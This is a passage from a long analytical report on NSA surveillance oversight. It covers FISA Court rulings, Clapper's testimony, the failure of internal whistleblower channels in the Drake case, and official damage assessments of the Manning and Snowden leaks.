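The government did not raise the last of these with the court until late 2008. The court ruled in the government's favor, but by then the program had been running under court orders for more than two years.

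Critics often call the FISA Court a rubber stamp because it almost never refuses an application. In 2012 it denied none of the 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance. Judges also approve nearly all ordinary wiretap applications, and the FISA Court's count of denials leaves out drafts that the government changed or abandoned after judges objected. Judge Reggie Walton, who then led the court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that judges' questions had led to substantial changes in about 24 percent of matters over three months in 2013. But Walton's figure offers little reassurance about bulk collection, because it counts an application to monitor one suspected spy the same as an application for most of the nation's call records.

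The judges' own opinions show that at times they did not know what they were approving. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned at a briefing that the NSA was automatically comparing incoming call records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of these had met the court's standard of reasonable suspicion. NSA staff had built the list before the court supervised the program, and officials had since described it inaccurately to the judges in sworn statements. The government blamed this partly on a misreading of the court's orders.

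In March 2009 Walton wrote that the agency had violated the suspicion rule so often that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively." For about six months he made the NSA get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. In May 2011 the government told the court that upstream collection was capturing bundles of unrelated messages, a problem it had not described when it won approval for Section 702. In an October ruling, Judge John Bates found part of the NSA's procedures unlawful and noted that this was the third "substantial misrepresentation" about a major program in less than three years.

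These rulings weaken the charge that the court was a rubber stamp, since both judges imposed real restrictions. They also show how much the court depended on the people it supervised. The alert list violated the court's orders for more than two and a half years, and the judges found out only when the government told them. The judges did not publish their findings until 2013.

### The circle in *Clapper v. Amnesty*

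Other courts could not easily review the surveillance. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke regularly with people abroad challenged Section 702 soon after Congress passed it in 2008. They argued that the government was very likely to intercept some of their calls and emails, and that they were already paying to avoid this, for example by flying overseas to meet clients in person.

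On February 26, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that their fear of interception was speculative. The government would have to target one of their foreign contacts, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get the FISA Court's approval, and intercept the contact's communications, and those would have to include messages to or from the plaintiffs. Alito wrote that an injury had to be "certainly impending", and that people could not create standing by spending money because they were afraid. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the interception was about as likely as most things that people expect to happen.

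As a result, critics of the program could not challenge secret surveillance unless they could prove it had reached them, and only the officials who kept it secret had that proof. The government had told the justices that someone could still bring a challenge, because prosecutors had to notify defendants if they used evidence derived from Section 702. But the Justice Department had not been giving such notice. It first notified a defendant in October 2013, after Snowden's disclosures had drawn attention to the issue.

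The leaked Verizon order gave some people the evidence they needed to sue, because it showed that the government was collecting their records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the Verizon business named in the order, and it sued on June 11, 2013, six days after *The Guardian* published the order. The conservative lawyer Larry Klayman also sued, but he used Verizon's wireless service, which the order did not name. In 2015 an appeals court in Washington set aside an early ruling in his favor because he had not shown that the NSA was collecting his records too.

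### Why the Second Circuit rejected the argument

The first rulings in open court conflicted. In Klayman's case, Judge Richard Leon found in December 2013 that the program probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper* recounts that Judge William Pauley upheld it eleven days later, relying on *Smith v. Maryland* as Eagan had. The FISA Court kept renewing the program, as many of its judges had since 2006.

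The ACLU appealed Pauley's ruling to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided on May 7, 2015, Judge Gerard Lynch concluded that Section 215 had never authorized the program. He accepted that "relevant" was a broad term and that Congress had wanted to give terrorism investigators something like the powers of a grand jury, but he objected that even the broadest grand jury subpoenas had limits. In one case, Western Union had to hand over about two years of money order applications above $1,000 from its main agent in Kansas City. In another, a doctor suspected of fraud had to produce at least seven years of patient files. Those demands affected many innocent people, but each concerned a defined investigation and a finite period, whereas the orders to phone companies covered everyone and had no foreseeable end.

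Lynch also thought that the government had ignored the requirement that the records be relevant to "an authorized investigation". The government spoke of counterterrorism in general and never identified a particular investigation to which the whole collection was relevant. It stored the records in case some later investigation needed them. Congress had also barred the FBI from using Section 215 for threat assessments. Even a threat assessment requires a reason to make the inquiry, so it would be odd for Congress to forbid using the law for threat assessments but let the NSA collect everyone's records with no specific inquiry in mind.

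Lynch's other main argument was that the government's reasoning would also cover Americans' financial records, medical records and email metadata. If records are relevant because a search tool works better with all of them, the only limit is how much data the government can store and search. He would have expected Congress to debate such a large change and to authorize it in unmistakable language.

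The Second Circuit had the better reading. Eagan was right that Congress had chosen a low standard and no longer required a link to a particular suspect, but under her argument the word "relevant" would exclude almost nothing. Lynch suggested that the two courts might have disagreed partly because his had heard lawyers argue both sides. But the question was less one-sided than his opinion makes it sound. Two of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also thought the government's reading was legally acceptable.

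Lynch did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution or order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already considering a replacement. *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (emptywheel, 2015) quotes a later opinion in which he wrote that Congress had endorsed his court's understanding of relevance when it banned bulk collection that June. The FISA Court never accepted that understanding. At the end of June, one of its judges wrote that Second Circuit rulings did not bind the court and that he disagreed with Lynch's. He let the program continue for a transition period of about five months.

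### What members of Congress could read

The government also argued that Congress had ratified the program by renewing Section 215 after learning of it. Courts generally presume that legislators know how judges have interpreted a law when they renew it unchanged. The May 2011 renewal passed by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House.

Some members of Congress knew about the mass collection. By law, the government had to give the intelligence and judiciary committees any FISA Court decision containing a significant interpretation of the surveillance law. In a classified paper prepared before the 2011 vote, the executive branch also disclosed that the program covered substantially all the calls handled by the companies, including calls within the United States, and that there had been compliance problems.

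Other members of Congress had a much harder time learning about the program. In 2010 they could read an earlier version of the paper only in a secure room, for a limited time and without their staff, and could not discuss it with them afterward. In 2011 the Senate Intelligence Committee shared the new paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. Those who had joined the House that January therefore had no chance to read either paper.

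Eagan nevertheless wrote that the executive branch and the committees had ensured that every member knew about the program or had the opportunity to know. She thought it unnecessary to ask how many had used that opportunity. Most House members had no such opportunity in 2011, and no opposing lawyer was at her hearing to point this out. The Second Circuit rejected the ratification argument because the public and many members of Congress had been unaware of the program.

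The members of Congress who knew about the mass collection could not explain it to voters. On the Senate floor in May 2011, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He could not say what the interpretation was, but in March 2013 he asked an official in public about the scale of the NSA's collection.

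### Clapper's answer to Wyden

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in open session on March 12, 2013. In a statement reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), Wyden said he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day in advance. *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives the full exchange.

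Wyden began by noting that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had denied that the agency kept "dossiers" on millions of Americans. Wyden said he did not know what a dossier meant in this context and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions, or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper said, "Not wittingly," and added that the agency might in some cases collect such data inadvertently.

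The answer was false, and it stood until *The Guardian* published the Verizon order 12 weeks later. Clapper and his office then explained it in several ways:

- On June 6 he told *National Journal* he had meant that the NSA did not "voyeuristically pore through" Americans' emails. He had not mentioned email at the hearing.
- Two days later he told NBC that the question was like being asked when he was going to stop beating his wife, and that he had given what he thought was the "least untruthful" answer, as the remark is usually quoted.
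- In a letter to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, dated June 21, he called his answer "clearly erroneous" and apologized. According to Threatpost's *DNI Clapper Says Statement to Congress About NSA Data Collection Was Erroneous*, he wrote that he had thought Wyden was asking about Section 702.
- In 2015 his office's top lawyer, Robert Litt, said that Clapper had not had a chance to review the question beforehand and had simply forgotten about the telephone program.

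The case that Clapper lied rests partly on the question's wording, since "any type of data at all" is hard to misunderstand. His office had received the question the day before, and Wyden gave him a second chance to answer within seconds. Wyden also asked Clapper's office to correct the answer after the hearing, and it did not do so publicly. The NBC interview is the most damaging evidence. Clapper said there that he had chosen the "least untruthful" answer, which implies he knew it was untrue and conflicts with his later explanation that he had misunderstood or forgotten. The answer was also untrue of collection under Section 702, because officials knew that its targets wrote to Americans and often wanted those messages.

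Clapper's defenders point out that the program was classified, the hearing was public, and even a refusal to answer might have suggested something to hide. Bob Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, told Contorno that Wyden was at fault for making Clapper choose between lying and revealing a secret. President Obama said Clapper should have been more careful but had felt caught between two bad options. However, Clapper had declined to answer other questions in public that same day, and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice noted that officials often put off such questions until a closed session.

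The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues instead that Clapper could not have meant to deceive the committee, because its members already knew the truth. He did mislead the public. This shifts some of the blame to the committee, which let the answer stand, as Clapper did, even though it could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without revealing what they were.

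Clapper's office later knew that his answer was wrong and let it stand publicly. It is less certain that he lied on purpose. His "least untruthful" remark suggests that he did, but he was defending himself in a hurry two days after the first stories, and he may have made the choice sound more deliberate than it was.

Lying to Congress is a crime only if the speaker does it knowingly and willfully, so doubt about Clapper's intent would have mattered in court. He could have pointed to his apology and claimed confusion. Senator Rand Paul called for his prosecution, and several House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate, but the department never charged him. He stayed in office until January 2017, and the five-year limit for bringing charges ran out in March 2018.

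In a German television interview in January 2014, Snowden called Clapper's testimony his "breaking point". By the House Intelligence Committee's dating, he had already been downloading in bulk for eight months when Clapper testified, so the testimony cannot explain why he began copying documents. It more plausibly explains why he decided to hand them over, since he sent Poitras the first encrypted file 19 days after the hearing. He was still collecting documents then, because the FISA Court issued the Verizon order behind *The Guardian*'s first story on April 25, six weeks after the hearing.

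## Why did complaints inside the system fail before Snowden?

Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. Drake was an NSA executive who took complaints about his agency to the Defense Department's inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing. The government later charged Drake under the Espionage Act. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) described Snowden as well aware of what had happened to Drake. Drake's case is the main evidence that Snowden had no safe way to complain, although Snowden would have made a different kind of complaint.

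### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s the NSA was intercepting far more digital traffic than its analysts could read. William Binney, a mathematician who had spent more than 30 years at the agency, developed ThinThread with the computer scientist Edward Loomis and the analyst Kirk Wiebe to handle the excess. The system used metadata to identify who was in contact with whom, then kept the content that seemed connected to a target. It also encrypted Americans' identities, so an analyst could study a pattern of contacts but needed legal approval to see the names. Binney put the cost at about $3 million. The NSA's lawyers objected that the system would still collect Americans' communications.

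The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred a much larger program called Trailblazer. He signed its charter in March 2000, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). Contractors were to build it largely from commercial technology and deliver a first working version in fiscal year 2009. The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight* recounts that the initial plan listed more than 1,000 priority items and that the project passed through three NSA divisions with different priorities. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most press estimates.

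A second dispute began after September 11, when the NSA started collecting Americans' communications data under a secret order from President Bush, without the FISA Court's approval. Binney came to believe the agency was using parts of ThinThread with the privacy protections removed. He, Wiebe and Loomis retired at the end of October 2001. Diane Roark, who oversaw the NSA's budget for the House Intelligence Committee, raised objections to the new surveillance with the committee's leaders and Hayden but did not change their minds. Drake, who had just joined the NSA as a senior executive, has said an agency lawyer told him the White House had approved the program.

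### The 2002 complaint and the audit

In September 2002 Roark, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Drake still worked at the NSA, so he supported them confidentially. They alleged that the agency had wasted money on Trailblazer and disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. The auditors treated this as a complaint about how the NSA bought technology and did not examine whether its surveillance was legal.

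Drake became one of the auditors' main sources. He gave them test reports and emails, and later said he had visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times in 18 months. They credited him with helping them get information that program staff had not readily provided. Many other people feared reprisals from management and agreed to talk only if the auditors withheld their names.

The auditors finished their report in December 2004, and it largely supported the complaint about Trailblazer. They found that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system "not capable of fully exploiting" the digital intelligence available. They also warned that the agency might end up with a less capable system that would "take longer and cost significantly more to develop". NSA managers disputed much of this and rejected two of the recommendations outright.

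An NSA test team that evaluated ThinThread in March 2002 found no technical reason not to deploy it, but also found almost no documentation for users, no clearly stated goals and too few staff with the right skills. These findings cast some doubt on Binney's claim that the agency could have put ThinThread into wide use before September 11.

The channel had partly worked, because professional auditors investigated and agreed with much of what the complainants told them. But Trailblazer continued for more than a year afterward, and the public could not read the report. A redacted version came out only in June 2011, when the Project On Government Oversight announced in *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* that it had obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

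### The raids and the case against Drake

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, and the FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources. On July 26, 2007, armed agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, but prosecutors never charged any of them.

Agents searched Drake's home that November. Unlike the others, he had been in contact with a reporter, Siobhan Gorman of *The Baltimore Sun*, who wrote in 2006 about mismanagement at the NSA. He told the FBI that he had given her unclassified information but acknowledged that some of it might have been classified. The NSA suspended his access, and he resigned in April 2008 rather than be fired.

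In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts, which carried up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors accused him of keeping classified documents at home, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI. They did not charge him with giving secrets to Gorman. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the documents in the Espionage Act counts related to his help with the audit.

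The case against Drake collapsed in June 2011, days before trial. Judge Richard Bennett had limited how much prosecutors could hide from the jury, and they withdrew evidence rather than reveal details of NSA technology. They then dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. Prosecutors had used the same computer-crime law against Manning.

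*Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes the sentencing hearing. The prosecutor wanted a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other government employees, and complained that Drake had received a $10,000 whistleblowing prize. Judge Bennett refused to fine him and imposed a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. He called the two and a half years between the search and the indictment "unconscionable" and said Drake had been through "four years of hell".

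Drake had complained to auditors and also talked to a reporter. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* concluded that the law protected his complaint, but that it had played no part in the loss of his clearance and job. The officials who acted against him testified that they had not known about the complaint and had relied on the FBI's investigation. The investigators did not examine his claim that managers had stripped him of responsibilities in 2004 and 2005, because they considered those events too old. In a statement that Common Dreams (2015) published, Drake called the seven-page report "shoddy".

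More importantly, the conclusion does not rule out that Drake lost his job because of his complaint. Even if the officials who suspended him knew nothing about it, the FBI could have come to suspect him because someone had identified him as a complainant. A senior member of the inspector general's own staff alleged something very similar.

### John Crane's allegation

John Crane, an assistant inspector general at the Defense Department whose responsibilities included whistleblowers, lost his job in 2013. Government Executive's *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG’s Office* (2016) reported that he later gave interviews under his own name after years of complaining anonymously.

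According to the Washington Examiner's *Claim*, Crane said that officials in his office had illegally given the complainants' names to FBI agents looking for the source of the 2005 leak. He also said that the office had destroyed documents that might have helped Drake's defense. During Drake's prosecution, the Justice Department had told the judge that most of the paper records of Drake's cooperation had been destroyed under what it called "a standard document destruction policy". Crane said the destruction was improper and that he had warned the office's general counsel, Henry Shelley, that it could look like obstruction of a criminal investigation.

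In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane's information revealed violations of law or rules. That finding justified an investigation but did not establish guilt. The Justice Department's inspector general took the case and cleared the Pentagon office in April 2018.

Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reported that Special Counsel Henry Kerner accepted the result that September, although his staff had been concerned about how the Pentagon inspector general's office preserved records. The National Archives (2015) opened its own inquiry after a press report and closed it in October 2018. Its closing letter quoted the Justice Department's finding that "all records supporting the audit were preserved" and that the destroyed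 paper was duplicate or unrelated. Shelley said he was vindicated. Crane accused the investigators of shielding a fellow inspector general's office and not using their full powers.

The official record therefore contradicts Crane's claim about the documents. It does not resolve his claim about the names, because the published conclusions of Kerner and the National Archives concerned the documents. The FBI searched the homes of all four people who signed the complaint, and then Drake's, which makes the claim plausible. But Roark had already confronted Hayden about the surveillance, and the three retired officials were known critics of the agency, so agents could have found them without help from the inspector general. Even if nobody passed on the names, other NSA employees could see that the FBI had raided the homes of people who complained.

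### The channels open in 2013

By the time Snowden began copying documents, someone with a complaint about the NSA could take it to the inspector general of the agency, the Defense Department, or the whole intelligence community. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also let employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first reported it to an inspector general, who had 14 days to decide whether it seemed credible. The head of the agency then had seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejected the complaint, the person could contact the committees directly after notifying the agency and following its security instructions.

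The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid reprisals. President Obama tried to fix this in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred agencies from punishing intelligence employees for proper disclosures, including by revoking their security clearances. It also let employees appeal to a panel of three inspectors general. Agencies had until July 2013 to write their procedures, and Snowden was already in Moscow by then.

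Contractors were harder to protect from retaliation because two organizations could punish them. Booz Allen could fire Snowden, and the NSA could remove his access, which would have had much the same effect.

| Source of protection | What it offered a contractor in spring 2013 |
|---|---|
| The 1998 act | A lawful route to Congress, but no ban on reprisal |
| Defense Department Regulation 5240.1-R, from 1982 | A ban on punishing people who reported "questionable" intelligence activities, with no right to sue |
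| The defense contractor statute | A ban on reprisal for reporting a violation of law related to a contract |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Job protections written for government employees, and uncertain coverage for contractors |

The House Intelligence Committee argued that Snowden was protected, relying mainly on the 1982 regulation. An official in the intelligence community inspector general's office had advised the committee's staff that the regulation applied to him. The committee also said that the contractor statute "likely" covered him, but conceded that his objections had nothing to do with a contract. On the 1998 act, it argued that Congress could give sources "informal" protection. Snowden was therefore wrong if he meant that contractors had no lawful channel. He had better grounds to doubt the protection, because it depended on the Defense Department to enforce its own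 regulation, and courts generally do not review security clearance decisions.

### Did Snowden complain?

Snowden told *The Washington Post* in December 2013 that he had taken his concerns to four superiors and shown colleagues a map of how much data the NSA collected in each country. In March 2014 he told the European Parliament that he had spoken to more than ten officials. The NSA said it had no record of these conversations.

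In May 2014 the government released the only relevant email exchange it said it had found. On April 5, 2013, Snowden wrote to the NSA's lawyers about a training course on collecting foreign communications. The course material seemed to give executive orders the same rank as laws passed by Congress, and he asked whether that was right. Three days later a lawyer replied that an executive order has the force of law but cannot override a statute, and Snowden did not write back.

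Snowden's question was reasonable for somebody worried about presidential power, but he did not mention a surveillance program or allege that anyone had broken the law. He also sent it five days after giving Poitras the link to an encrypted file, so it cannot have been an attempt to solve the problem before going to the press.

Snowden said the release was incomplete. In 2016 VICE News obtained hundreds more pages of NSA records, which showed that he had also spoken in person to a member of the agency's compliance staff. According to the House committee's account of this meeting, which gives his case little support, he had failed a test on the Section 702 rules, complained that it was rigged, and calmed down when the training officer told him he could retake it.

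The committee found no evidence that Snowden had ever raised legal or moral objections to the surveillance with an official, and wrote that none of his supervisors or co-workers remembered him doing so. Some did remember him criticizing government policy more generally. The lack of records proves little about spoken remarks, and colleagues had good reason not to admit hearing a warning. He may well have voiced doubts at work, but there is no good evidence that he complained formally to an inspector general, a compliance officer or Congress.

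### Complaints about programs that a court had approved

An inspector general investigates by checking whether people followed the rules. The problem with the NSA's alert list of phone numbers suited this process, because an employee could have pointed to the FISA Court's order and to the numbers listed in violation of it.

To complain about the telephone records program as a whole, Snowden would have had to argue that the court misread the law when it approved the collection. An inspector general could not overrule the court's judges. At a Georgetown University event in February 2014, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, said he would have told Snowden that 15 federal judges had certified the program, and that his office might have been able to explain Snowden's misperceptions to him. Two years later, a panel of other inspectors general found that Ellard had retaliated against an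 NSA whistleblower, a finding he disputed.

The 1998 act had the same limitation. Its definition of an urgent concern covered serious abuses and violations of law but excluded "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The definition also covered false statements to Congress about intelligence activities, so Snowden could in principle have reported Clapper's answer to Wyden. But his complaint would have gone to the intelligence committees, which already knew the answer was false. Wyden already knew most of what Snowden could have told him about the telephone program, and Snowden could not have given him permission to discuss it in public.

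The committees did not know everything, however. When the story about Angela Merkel's phone broke in October 2013, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said its members had not been properly informed about spying on allied leaders. Snowden could have told the committees something new about that spying, and perhaps about the tapping of Google's cables, which no court had approved. This is the best argument that he should have tried Congress first, but it applies to only part of his archive, which does not include the Verizon order he is best known for revealing.

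Drake's experience shows that the channels could also fail when no court had approved a program. He questioned the warrantless surveillance in 2001, when there was a strong case that it violated FISA, and he says he was told that the president had authorized it. Government lawyers had secretly decided that the program was legal, so officials who might have acted on a complaint could treat it as a disagreement about the law.

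### Protection since 2013

In July 2014 Congress wrote the main protections of Obama's directive into law for intelligence employees. In January 2018 it extended them to contractors in the same act that renewed Section 702. A contractor in Snowden's position can now challenge a firing or the loss of a clearance as a reprisal if the disclosure went to an authorized recipient, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. The law still does not protect anyone who gives classified information to a journalist, and intelligence workers generally cannot take a reprisal claim to court.

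Reprisal claims over clearances also remain hard to win. The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes a case that the Defense Department's inspector general closed in February 2025. Investigators concluded that, because of separate findings of misconduct, officials would have taken the same action against the person's clearance even without the protected disclosures. As in Drake's case, the outcome depended on whether officials had an independent reason to act.

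These protections depend on inspectors general who can resist their agencies and the White House. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

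In January 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general, since he could give the notice and fire them again. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new limits on complaints to the department's inspector general and said there would be no more anonymous ones. Confidentiality had allowed Drake to help the auditors while he still worked at the NSA.

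Complaints meant for Congress have also been delayed. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a classified complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had not reached the intelligence committees eight months after an intelligence official filed it. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it. Senior members of Congress could read it only after the newspaper's report.

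## How much harm did the disclosures do?

Anyone can read a published document, including enemies, allies and the people named in it, whereas a complaint to an inspector general stays inside the government. Officials began to measure the consequences within days of WikiLeaks' first large release. A damage assessment is an official review of the harm a disclosure has done or could do. Reviewers identify the exposed documents, then ask whether agencies have lost ways of collecting intelligence, whether anyone is in danger, what repairs will cost and whether foreign partners have become less willing to help.

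Much of a damage assessment is prediction. Reviewers usually start before an enemy has had time to react, so they list what a capable enemy could do with each document. They may be right that a report endangers an informant even if nobody ever attacks the informant. To demonstrate harm, they need evidence that the leak led to a death, or caused a source to stop talking or a target to stop communicating. Damage assessments also leave out any benefit to the public, so they cannot show whether a disclosure did more good than harm.

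### The Pentagon's reviews of Manning's files

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a review on July 29, 2010, four days after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, according to O'Brien's *Damage Assessments*. Brigadier General Robert Carr of the Defense Intelligence Agency led the task force. More than 20 agencies went line by line through over 740,000 pages that WikiLeaks had or might have had, and the task force finished a 107-page report in June 2011. Prosecutors cited parts of the report at Manning's court-martial, but her lawyers could not read it. The public first saw it in 2017, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with more than half of it blacked out.

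BuzzFeed News' *Secret Government Report* quotes the main findings. The task force expected the Afghan documents to have no "significant impact" on American operations, but it thought they could do "serious damage" to informants, the Afghan population, and American and NATO intelligence collection. It had "high confidence" that the Iraq reports and the diplomatic cables would have no direct personal impact on current and former American leaders in Iraq.

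BuzzFeed News concluded that the leaks did no real harm to US interests, but the task force's findings don't go that far. Its finding on Iraq concerned American leaders, not the Iraqis who had talked to American patrols, and it thought the heaviest effect would probably be on the lives of Afghans, Iraqis and others who had cooperated. The report does weaken the claim that Manning crippled the war effort.

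An earlier military study, described in BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*, was more alarming. In January 2011, a team from the Pentagon's organization for countering homemade bombs examined 111,000 of the leaked reports. According to slides released by the Defense Intelligence Agency, readers with experience in bomb disposal, special forces and Army intelligence checked a random sample of 1,890 by hand and judged that about 36 percent contained something insurgents could use. A computer search, built partly from the readers' early results, flagged about 40 percent of the full set, or 44,000 reports. The team rated some 14,000 of these as high severity because they hinted at how coalition forces collected intelligence or showed what those forces knew about insurgents' connections.

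The team predicted that insurgents would change their tactics and that the release of local people's names would lead to more "intimidation and/or assassination". It based these predictions on reading the reports and did not study attacks that came after publication.

### Did anyone die because of the war reports?

Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said soon after the Afghan release that WikiLeaks might already have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on its hands. Denise Lind, the judge at Manning's court-martial, ruled that actual harm was irrelevant to whether Manning had broken the law. Harm became relevant at sentencing, where Carr was the first prosecution witness on July 31, 2013.

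Carr testified that his task force had found the names of more than 900 Afghans who were potentially at risk. He said he knew of one death, that of an Afghan whom the Taliban claimed to have killed because of his link to the information in the reports. Carr admitted to a defense lawyer that the man's name was not in the documents, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* (2013). Lind said she would "completely disregard" the testimony about the killing. Carr also did not know of anyone in Iraq who had died because the reports named them.

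Other parts of his testimony help explain why. According to Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths*, none of the people named in the reports were listed as human intelligence sources, whom the military usually identified by number in a different database. Most of those at risk had only spoken to a patrol. Some had died before the leak, and others turned out to be insurgents. The names appeared only in English spellings, which could make them harder to match to a person.

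Rear Admiral Kevin Donegan, who had issued the orders to warn Afghans, disagreed that this made them safe. He said that the location, date and time in a report could identify someone whose name was misspelled, and that the Taliban did not care whether a person was formally a source. In Courthouse News' *U.S. Had to Help Afghans Manning Left Vulnerable, Witness Testifies*, he described an operation that began in 2010 and ended with a final report in May 2011. In some areas, troops had to notify entire villages.

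Prosecutors credited these warnings for the lack of proven deaths. That may be true of the people the military reached, but nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. Carr said his task force could not find some of those named, and a Taliban killing in a remote district may leave no evidence of why the victim was chosen. Even so, after three years of searching, the government could not link a death to the leak in open court, though it had every reason to present one at sentencing. The leak probably did not cause large numbers of killings, although it may have contributed to some that nobody traced.

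Carr did describe lesser harms. Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial* summarizes his testimony that the leak had revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating. The court heard more evidence in closed session, so the public record may understate the damage.

The government's position changed little when it pursued Julian Assange. At his extradition hearing in London in 2020, the government's lawyer James Lewis said some sources named in the documents had disappeared, but the United States could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause, according to Press Gazette's *Julian Assange extradition*. When Assange pleaded guilty in 2024, Judge Ramona Manglona noted the government's statement that there was "no personal victim". According to The Courier, she inferred that the publication had caused no known physical injury. The Justice Department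 then objected that Assange had endangered lives, according to the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group. Both could be right, because a publication can endanger people without causing any known injury.

### The cables and the loss of candor

Gates gave his best-known judgment on November 30, 2010, two days after WikiLeaks and its partners began publishing the State Department cables. He said it was overwrought to call the leak a "meltdown" or a "game-changer" and predicted "fairly modest" consequences for foreign policy. According to the transcript, the Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen from the Pentagon* (2010), he argued that other governments dealt with the United States because they needed, feared or respected it, not because they trusted it to keep secrets. He added that officials in the 1970s had wrongly feared that foreign intelligence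 services would stop sharing information once Congress began to oversee the agencies.

Gates's argument was about relations between governments, which usually have strong reasons to keep talking. An activist who criticized his own government to an American diplomat had more to lose and could stop talking. Gates also made his argument nine months before the full, unredacted cables came out.

The State Department's evidence at Manning's sentencing was mostly about these private contacts. Patrick Kennedy, the undersecretary for management, said that some foreign officials, business leaders, journalists and educators had become reluctant to speak freely. When Lind asked how many, he answered that a "relatively small number" had said so, according to PBS's *Just How Damaging Were Manning's WikiLeaks?* (2013). He explained that "it's impossible to know what someone is not sharing with you", the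 Associated Press reported. That makes lost candor hard to measure, but it also means that Kennedy could not show how large the loss was.

Kennedy's department had never finished its damage assessment. According to the Bradley Manning Support Network's *Patrick Kennedy attempts to support claim of Cablegate's "chilling effect"*, he told the court that he was reviewing a draft in August 2011, when the full cables were about to come out. He dropped the draft because it described the damage only up to that point. The network campaigned for Manning's release, but PBS also reported that the draft was never completed. If officials thought the harm was still growing, it is hard to see why the department did not write a new one in the next two years.

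The evidence of harm to individuals is stronger. Michael Kozak, an acting assistant secretary of state, testified that the cables had identified people who worked with the United States, exposing them to violence or prison, and that the department had helped some of them move. *US says Manning leak hurt human rights work* reports that he would give the number only in closed session. One public case is that of the journalist Argaw Ashine, who fled Ethiopia in September 2011 after officials questioned him about a government source mentioned in a cable that named him. The Committee to Protect Journalists called it the first case it had confirmed of a cable causing direct repercussions for a journalist. Such forced moves are the clearest demonstrated harm from any of Manning's material, and they resulted from the cables, the documents she said she had been least certain were harmless.

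### How many documents did Snowden take?

NSA investigators used forensic evidence of Snowden's downloads to reach the official figure of 1.5 million documents. They left out another 374,000 files from an Army message system because the files were blank, according to the House Intelligence Committee.

Automated downloading would produce blank files like these, and the committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything in the archive. His programs could therefore plausibly have fetched more than a million files. It is harder to prove that he took all of them out of the building, because gathering files on a network drive and copying them to a portable drive were separate steps.

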